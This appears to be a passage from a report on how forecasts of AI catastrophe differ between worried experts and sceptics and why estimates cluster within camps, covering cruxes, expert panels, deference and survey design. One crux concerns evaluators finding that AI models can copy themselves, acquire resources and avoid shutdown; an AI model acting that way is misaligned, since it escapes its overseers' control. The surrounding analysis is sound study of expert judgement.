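The gap between the medians shrank from 5.8 log-odds units to 5.3, and much of that small change came from the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six of the 11 worried experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public. They moved from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These drops add up to 38 of the roughly 51 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total, or about three-quarters of the fall in its mean. The person who moved to 18% had also been thinking harder about regulation, which the project may have prompted.

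Another worried expert had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arose, which looks more like the result of an argument. One shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover short of catastrophe, and so may have been just as worried as before. The sixth worried expert gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. The project had no comparison group who gave two estimates without joining the discussion, so nobody can say how far eight weeks of news alone would have moved the estimates.

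### Did either group draw together?

The range of the worried experts' estimates shrank from 61 percentage points to about 53, but it grew very slightly in log-odds. Their estimates had moved towards zero, where the same gap in log-odds covers fewer percentage points.

The sceptics' range shrank on both scales. Their mean fell while their median rose. The person who started at 3% came down by at least one percentage point, which is more than all 11 estimates fell in total, so the other ten must have risen slightly overall. This suggests the sceptics drew together a little. But a range depends on only two people's estimates, and the corrected typo may account for some of the change.

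Even a clear narrowing would be weak evidence of what happens inside a camp, because the calls paired people from opposite sides. In the Colorado experiment, people talked only to others from their own city. A comparable test for AI risk would have the worried experts talk only to one another for eight weeks, and the sceptics do the same.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which here meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe by 2100. A question counted for more if its answer would change estimates a lot and if people were unsure what the answer would be. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising.

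Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and almost all of their disagreement will disappear.

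The real participants disagreed much more about what events would mean. Their best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of the pair, one sceptic and one worried expert, for whom this crux had its median effect.

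| | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators reach this conclusion, the gap will widen, because the worried expert will become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The gap will narrow only if they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's forecasts into a 22.2% chance that evaluators will reach it. The expected gap is then

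0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is one point less than the current gap. Their own figure for the reduction is 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The reduction is small partly because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction. The worried expert's two possible future estimates, weighted by that expert's own forecast, average to the current one: 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. So the worried expert should expect the gap to stay about the same on average. The calculated gap shrinks only because the sceptic thinks the alarming conclusion is less likely, which gives more weight to the case where the worried expert's estimate falls.

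Sceptics have even less room to expect a change in their estimates. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later being at 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Evidence could still move them. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators reached the alarming conclusion, but saw only a 1% chance that they would.

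People in the same group also disagreed about what future events would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The organisers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried experts' median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every worried expert. But six of the worried experts said such growth would lower their estimate of catastrophe, and five said it would raise it. Some participants thought it would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Two members of a camp can therefore have the same estimate of catastrophe today and different estimates after the same event.

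### Waiting for one's peers

For both groups, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. For the worried experts, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved.

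| Event by 2030 | Group answering | Chance of event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Worried experts | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Researchers' estimates halve | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Researchers' estimates halve | Worried experts | 20% | 6% | 32% |

These medians suggest that the typical sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if superforecasters changed their minds, but would stay the same if alignment researchers did. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about researchers would ignore the result completely. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so a change in their views would be no clear reason to follow them. The worried experts were somewhat more willing to learn from the other side's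 authorities.

The question about researchers would therefore probably push the groups apart. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The most likely result is that the researchers stay worried, which would make the worried expert more worried and not affect the sceptic. Statements since then suggest the same result, as Soares puts the chance of extinction at 95% or more on current trends and Christiano has become more alarmed since 2023. Unless one of them reverses course, the other three would all have to halve their estimates to change that result.

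The question about peers was the most informative on the list, but all the questions were weak. Its answer would give the median sceptic only 1.15%, and the median worried expert only 2.43%, of what they would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for why peers matter. People may defer to their social or intellectual circle, or they may take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence has turned up. The researchers think the second is more likely but leave it to future work to distinguish the two.

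The sceptics' indifference to alignment researchers fits both explanations, since they may not belong to the researchers' circle, or they may think they can learn little about AI from the researchers' opinions. A follow-up survey could ask participants to imagine that their peers had changed their minds for reasons the participants had read and found weak. Participants who defer to their peers would still change their estimates, while those who treat their peers' opinions as information would change theirs much less. Either way, the estimates of colleagues who respond to one another are not independent. If ten people all change their estimates because one of them read an alarming result, their agreement reflects only one piece of evidence.

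### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups nearly agreed on how likely a wider set of harms was over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the set included a halving of the world's population and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives each group's median probability, for each period, that at least one of these harms would happen.

| Period | Sceptics | Worried experts |
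|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period, but they show that the worried experts expect the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years.

With the deadline still at 2100, adding the milder harms cut the gap from 5.3 log-odds units to 1.9 but widened it from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the period to 3023 then reduced the gap to 0.4 log-odds units, or 10 percentage points. The milder harms therefore account for most of the narrowing in log-odds, but all of the narrowing in percentage points comes from the longer period.

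Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried experts). But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried expert expected this in 2045. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They also thought an AI was very unlikely to exterminate humanity deliberately this century (0.02%, against 12% for the worried experts). They gave a slightly higher chance than the worried experts did that people would misuse AI in ways that cause a large drop in well-being (4% against 2%).

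None of this required anyone to change their mind, so it isn't convergence. The groups also remained separate. The median sceptic gave humanity a better chance of avoiding every harm on the list than at least three-quarters of the worried experts did.

### The same question nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows how opinions move when people follow the news without an organised debate. In April and May 2026, Wave 8 of the panel repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

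| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Both groups' estimates rose, but the superforecasters' rose more, so the gap between them halved from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. AI advanced a good deal in those nine months, which is enough to explain why experts and superforecasters raised their estimates. They could also have read each other's earlier answers, which the institute publishes.

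Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest. About 74% of the panel stayed within one level of their first forecast, but 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. A level is the distance between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of the panel changed their view substantially.

It's unclear whether the experts also came to agree more closely with one another. The share who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests some convergence, but the other experts' estimates could have become more scattered. The scale also measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good or bad, so an expert who thinks level 10 the most likely may expect either a catastrophe or a golden age.

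### Showing experts one another's answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, so that they can influence one another without meeting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts between September and November 2025. This is the University of Queensland study mentioned earlier, which defines catastrophe broadly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks among the participants, so the panel was not a single camp.

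Showing people the group's answers can produce agreement even if they learn nothing new about AI. Suppose five experts put a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 63%. After seeing the results, each moves a quarter of the way towards the mean of 20%. After two such revisions, their estimates are about 10%, 12%, 14%, 20% and 44%. The standard deviation has dropped from 22 points to 13, while the mean is still 20%.

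Moving towards the average can be sensible because errors in independent guesses tend to cancel out. But the second revision adds much less information than the first, since everyone's answer already reflects everyone else's. A group that reaches close agreement may therefore be no better informed than it was after one round.

Other features of a Delphi study also affect the spread. Experts may discover that they understood a definition differently, and correcting that removes an apparent disagreement. People with unusual views may also drop out, and 58 of the 272 experts in this study did not finish all three rounds. On the other hand, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged.

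Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final answers but not how the spread changed from round to round, so the study can't show how much the experts converged. A lot of disagreement remained at the end. The panel's mean probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts were eligible to answer, and perhaps 95 of them stayed to the end. For a group of that size, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. The spread was about the same among the AI researchers in 2023 and the people at the Summit on Existential Security, though those groups answered different questions.

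The panel agreed more closely on who is vulnerable to AI risks. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Consensus is easier to reach at the top of the scale because ratings cannot go any higher. On severity, the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where they can start from past losses.

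## Why might members of a camp agree?

Estimates within a camp cluster, though less closely than the camp's reputation suggests. In 2021, all five answers from MIRI were 60% or more, while the typical answer from other named employers was about 26%. At least five processes could produce this clustering, and several may operate in one organisation at once.

| Explanation | How agreement arises | What to expect if it is the main cause |
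|---|---|---|
| Selection | People join organisations whose leaders share their view | Newcomers agree with their colleagues before they start, and hardly change afterwards |
| Shared evidence and models | Members read the same research and reason about it alike | Members give the same reasons and respond alike to the same news |
| Deference | Members give weight to a leader's or colleagues' opinions | Estimates that take others' opinions into account agree more than those that leave them out |
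| Pressure on what people say | Members report numbers their audience will accept | Public answers agree more than anonymous ones |
| Shared wording | Members use the same loose sense of "doom", or the same stock number | Agreement shrinks once a survey defines the event for everyone |

A small within-camp spread fits every row, so measuring the spread more precisely would not help to choose between them.

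### Agreement on arrival

When Conjecture published its staff poll, one reader argued that the results would have looked much the same however dangerous AI is, because an organisation attracts people who share its leader's views, perhaps slightly less strongly. The staff median of 70%, compared with about 90% for Conjecture's leader, Connor Leahy, fits this argument. Similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would have impressed the reader much more, presumably because few people work there out of fear of AI.

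Members of a camp may also agree because people choose camps whose strategies fit their estimates. *aog's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, describes two influential scenes. One includes MIRI, Conjecture and Pause AI, and its members share a high p(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and focuses on technical safety work alongside the labs. Someone with a p(doom) of 95% has little reason to help a lab proceed more carefully, while someone at 15% may find that worthwhile, so the two could end up in different camps without anyone influencing them. The post adds, however, that most people within each scene disagree on many important questions.

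This kind of sorting can be partial. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is a first-hand account by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on clear thinking and belonged to the same social circle. The researcher turned down a better-paid job at Google to join MIRI, and had already worked out on her own several ideas in the essays its staff admired. She still disagreed with her colleagues about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

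She also suspects that MIRI would not have hired her if she had tended to trust her own judgement over an organisation's story. If she is right, selection and deference are hard to separate, because an employer can select people who will later defer.

If selection alone explained the agreement, people's views would stop changing once they joined a camp. One critic of the field observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of these organisations are based, often come to think AI is more dangerous, and saw this as a sign of unhealthy social influence. The critic gave no figures, and people who are already growing more worried have more reason to move there. But if the pattern is real, selection can't fully explain the agreement.

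### The same evidence, read the same way

Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey, offered a more innocent explanation for the Bay Area effect. The idea of AIs rising up to kill everyone sounds very strange to him, and he found it easier to weigh the arguments on both sides after thinking through concrete scenarios and having peers to discuss them with. He accepted that there is some social distortion, but thought society at large distorts opinion more, in the opposite direction.

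The evidence a camp shares may be lopsided. The same critic worried that no community has looked as hard for arguments against the danger as this one has for arguments in favour. Bensinger replied that this matters less in a mature field, because even a tenfold difference in effort distorts the search for a thousandth argument much less than the search for a tenth. That should reassure someone who has examined the whole debate, but a newcomer who reads ten recommended essays still depends on whoever chose them.

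People can also agree because they share a standard of evidence. In a discussion of why many machine-learning researchers seem unworried, one commenter suggested that these researchers give little weight to abstract arguments without direct data. The philosopher David Thorstad would set a fairly high standard, and a laboratory scientist with no patience for philosophy would set a higher one. If a shared standard explains why the sceptics agree, they should all revise their estimates after a serious accident, and none should do so after reading a new essay.

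Shared models seem to explain only part of the agreement among worried people. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried experts split six to five on whether explosive economic growth would lower or raise their estimates, and DeepMind's alignment team was divided on 16 of Yudkowsky's 43 arguments. If the members of these groups agreed because they reasoned alike, they should have disagreed less often about the reasons. Shared news had some effect, since three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates cited the response of policymakers and the public.

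### Independent impressions and deference

*Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a belief that someone forms without deferring to what others believe. Such a belief can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered belief allows for deference. The distinction goes back to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others".

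Suppose someone's own reasoning leads to 40%, but people she trusts equally tend to say 10%. She might settle on 20%. She could then honestly report either 40% as her own impression or 20% as her all-things-considered estimate. If everyone in a camp adjusts like this, their all-things-considered estimates will be closer together than their impressions. A reader who was surprised by the wide spread in Bensinger's survey predicted this result and suggested asking for both numbers. Nobody seems to have published such a survey on AI catastrophe.

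Deferring to other people changes some estimates much more than others. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate falls from above 50% to 10–20% when he takes others' views into account. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, whose forecast gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, thinks deference would make that forecast only slightly wider and its median slightly later. The commenter usually states numbers close to the version without deference, so that other people don't copy a figure that is already partly copied. If many researchers do the same, a camp's public estimates will differ more than the beliefs its members act on.

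In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums named the people they deferred to most about when powerful AI will arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast for Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who defers to all three may be consulting little more than one source.

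The survey probably overcounts people who rely on their own judgment. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they had only intuitions, confusion and beliefs picked up from the people around them. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey covered AI timelines, not the risk of catastrophe. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people who don't have time to form their own view to name their source, and suggests that doing so would also help discussions of p(doom).

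Yudkowsky's influence on catastrophe estimates draws more comment than anyone else's. His post "Death with Dignity" treated humanity's early death as virtually certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says the post contained few substantial arguments and could not have had nearly as much impact if someone else had written it. This is fair evidence that people pay special attention to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show how many changed their estimates.

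In a separate online argument, one participant said that it was mainly Yudkowsky and some MIRI staff who were nearly certain of doom, and that their followers deferred to them a great deal. Another objected that he had recently been to a lunch for 10 to 15 people with estimates above 75%, including at least one each from FHI, DeepMind and CHAI. However, many of the guests had worked with MIRI or had other contact with it. People at several organisations therefore held very high estimates, but they may not have reached them independently.

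The former MIRI researcher describes direct pressure to defer. She says that people tried hard to convince her that human-level AI was coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed about timing, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She adds that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject this reasoning.

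Her account is about timing, not p(doom), and it is one person's memory of a period when she says some of her fears were paranoid. Another former employee of MIRI and CFAR also had complaints about working there, but called them ordinary workplace problems unrelated to anything she described. That person thought it was a good sign that many staff members discussed her criticisms openly. There are fewer first-hand accounts from the Constellation network and the labs, and most public statements by lab employees are about the danger itself.

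### What people are willing to say

Readers of Bensinger's survey discussed whether researchers tone down their estimates in public. One had collected about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organisations, and was surprised that the new survey's results ranked about fourth highest. Another admitted to unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities of powerful AI within ten years when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting, and noticed only after two such conversations. They had also felt uneasy in the August 2020 survey of safety researchers about giving 65% to events that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, but they gave their real numbers.

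Bensinger listed several reasons why pessimists might keep quiet. People who call a risk likely sound like cranks, while those who call it unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists. Pessimists may also fear causing panic, or may not want to spend time answering critics. Chance could add to the effect. If the first few people to publish estimates happened to be optimists, other optimists would find it easier to follow.

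The reader who had collected the estimates replied that, if so, anonymous surveys should give higher numbers than public statements. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. The uneasy respondent thought only the 2020 survey was comparable, because one of the others dated from 2008 and the third had polled AI researchers in general. One of the 2020 survey's organisers revealed that its median was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's, although the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe. The organiser thought MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's sample might partly explain the gap, but the median in Bensinger's survey was still 26% among people at other named employers.

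Anonymity therefore doesn't reliably raise estimates, or at least not by enough to outweigh differences in wording and in who replies. It also may not remove the pressure. The uneasy respondent believed the 2020 survey was anonymous and still worried about making the community look weird. All these comparisons concern how high the estimates are. Testing whether pressure makes colleagues look more united would require comparing the spread of the same people's public and anonymous answers.

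Social pressure probably pushes people in different directions depending on their audience. One sceptic described "massive social pressure" in effective altruism circles to take arguments for doom seriously, and thought people who privately consider them nonsense often politely call the matter uncertain. Someone replied that sceptics may tone down their views inside the movement while believers tone theirs down outside it. Another sceptical-leaning contributor denied feeling much pressure and said people had mostly ignored his arguments. But a reader pointed out that his estimates were close to the community's median, whereas some sceptics put the risk closer to the chance of being killed by lightning.

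Readers of Transformer, a publication about AI, made similar complaints in 2026. One wrote that newcomers to AI safety organisations who don't accept the doom view are "made to feel crazy or ostracized", and another strongly agreed. Neither named an organisation, so we can't tell from their comments how common this is. Field also notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults. Such labels make it harder for people to move towards the other side's estimate.

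Not everyone thinks the pressure has much effect. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that people torn between a 25% and a 90% risk sound hesitant to elected officials, even when they are sure the race to superintelligence is reckless. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted this was a big effect and said he knew nobody who spoke without conviction for that reason. Another participant in the discussion guessed that such people hesitate because they fear their position is unpalatable.

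Some sceptics look for evidence in what people do with their money. One suggested asking people with very high estimates whether they have taken out loans, since they should not expect to live long enough to repay them in full. Kokotajlo said he had put off repaying his family's student debt and had bought a car on credit with the longest loan term possible. A critic of the test replied that no known loan lets people gain much from predicting doom, because anyone who spends the money loses the means to repay it if the world survives. Another participant had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on reducing AI risk. Sacrifices like this suggest that the worry is sincere, but someone might make the same sacrifice with an estimate of 20% or 90%.

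### A shared phrase

Members of a camp may give the same number without sharing the same estimate. One commenter noticed that people often put the risk at 5% but rarely at 0.1% or 0.001%, although the factors behind any forecast are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The commenter suspects that 5% often means "can't rule it out". If so, the answers of colleagues who all say 5% should scatter when a survey uses a different format. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on the public fits this idea, because the median fell from 5% to one in 30 million when people answered in odds.

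But some people reach 5% through specific reasoning. An employee of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described finding the arguments of very worried experts persuasive and arriving at a middling estimate, then lowering it to about 5% because of doubts about those experts' social environment. A colleague who gives the same number might also have deferred to experts and then adjusted downward, or might have made a detailed calculation or meant 5% as a figure of speech, and we could only find out by asking for their reasons.

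A vaguely defined event can also hide disagreement. Bensinger asked about a future worth "drastically less" than it could have been, but didn't specify how much less. He would count a permanent loss of 10% of the future's potential value, while some readers thought the phrase meant losing most of it. One of them suggested asking about losses of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, but not asking one person all five questions, because each answer might influence the next.

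Exact thresholds should affect some camps more than others. People who think that a failure with powerful AI would almost always destroy nearly all of the future's value should give the same estimate at every threshold. Those who expect a mixture of total and partial losses should give lower estimates as the threshold rises, and the estimates of colleagues who expect different mixtures will diverge. If shared wording is important, its effect should be small around MIRI and larger among people with estimates in the tens of percent. Wording can't explain most of the gap between camps, because everyone in the 2023 collaboration answered about the same defined event and the medians still ended at 0.12% and 20%.

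### Ten estimates or one?

Two people who have the same evidence and reason well should reach similar conclusions, so agreement within a camp is not a fault in itself. If ten colleagues have read the same research, a wide spread in their estimates suggests that some of them have misjudged it. Outsiders often treat agreement among many experts as stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but whether it is depends on how independent the experts are.

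Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size. Call the distance between a person's estimate and the best estimate anyone could make from the available evidence that person's error. Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, the average of m people would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

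m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten people with r = 0.5, m is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Hiring more people hardly raises m, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At r = 0.5, that limit is 2, so a thousand colleagues count as fewer than two independent people.

A modest amount of copying is enough to produce such correlations. Suppose ten people and one well-known researcher each form an initial estimate in log-odds, with independent errors that are typically 1 unit. The ten people then move part of the way towards the researcher's estimate.

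| Weight on the researcher's estimate | Within-camp spread | r | Effective sample size | Typical error of one member | Typical error of the camp's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving the researcher half the weight helps each member, whose typical error falls from 1 to 0.71 because their estimate now combines two judgements. But it hurts anyone who wants to learn from the camp as a whole, because the error of the camp's average rises from 0.32 to 0.52. The within-camp spread also halves, so the camp looks more reliable even though its average has become less so. People can avoid this conflict by acting on their all-things-considered estimates but sharing their impressions. *EA Concepts* recommends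 sharing first impressions in group discussions so that everyone can learn from each participant's own experience.

Nobody can infer r from a camp's estimates alone, because an error that all its members share doesn't add to the spread between them. Ten people who independently measure a table will also agree closely, and their average will be accurate. But the distance between camps offers a clue. If one camp agrees on about 95% and another on about 0.1%, they can't both be close to the best estimate, so the members of at least one camp must share a large error. Sceptics who all rely on the same argument are as vulnerable to shared error as people who all rely on Yudkowsky.

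### Following newcomers from before they join

A study could separate the explanations by questioning people when they apply to an organisation, before hiring decisions. It would need to include several AI safety groups, labs and more sceptical research departments. All applicants would give an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate for the same defined event, explain their reasons, and say how they would respond to particular future events. The researchers would repeat the questions at intervals for two years, to both successful and unsuccessful applicants.

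Suppose that the standard deviation of catastrophe estimates is 2.0 log-odds units among all applicants and 1.3 among those who later get jobs. Selection explains this difference, because nobody has started work yet. Two years later, the standard deviation has fallen from 1.3 to 0.9 among those hired, and from 1.3 to 1.2 among similar applicants who narrowly missed out. Events that everyone followed could explain a drop of 0.1 in both groups. That would leave 0.3 of the 0.4 drop among those hired to be explained by what happened at work.

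The other answers would help explain that remainder. If people's independent impressions also moved closer together, and they began to give the same reasons, the likely cause would be shared evidence and models. If only their all-things-considered estimates moved closer together, the cause would be deference. To detect pressure, the researchers could tell a random half of participants that colleagues will see their answers under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. They could also ask another random group about "doom" without defining it, which would show how much agreement depends on loose wording.

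The researchers would have to keep questioning people who leave, since a camp can appear to converge when its dissenters resign. They should also question some newcomers only at the end, in case answering repeatedly changes people's estimates. The hardest part would be finding enough participants. A standard deviation estimated from 30 people could be off by about a quarter in either direction, which is nearly as much as the fall from 1.3 to 0.9, and MIRI is too small to supply even 30 newcomers quickly. Training fellowships would be a more practical place to start, because they admit whole groups on a fixed date and turn away applicants who are nearly as strong. If a fellowship filled its last few places by lottery, the researchers could compare the applicants who won places with those who didn't, since the two groups would differ only by chance at the start.
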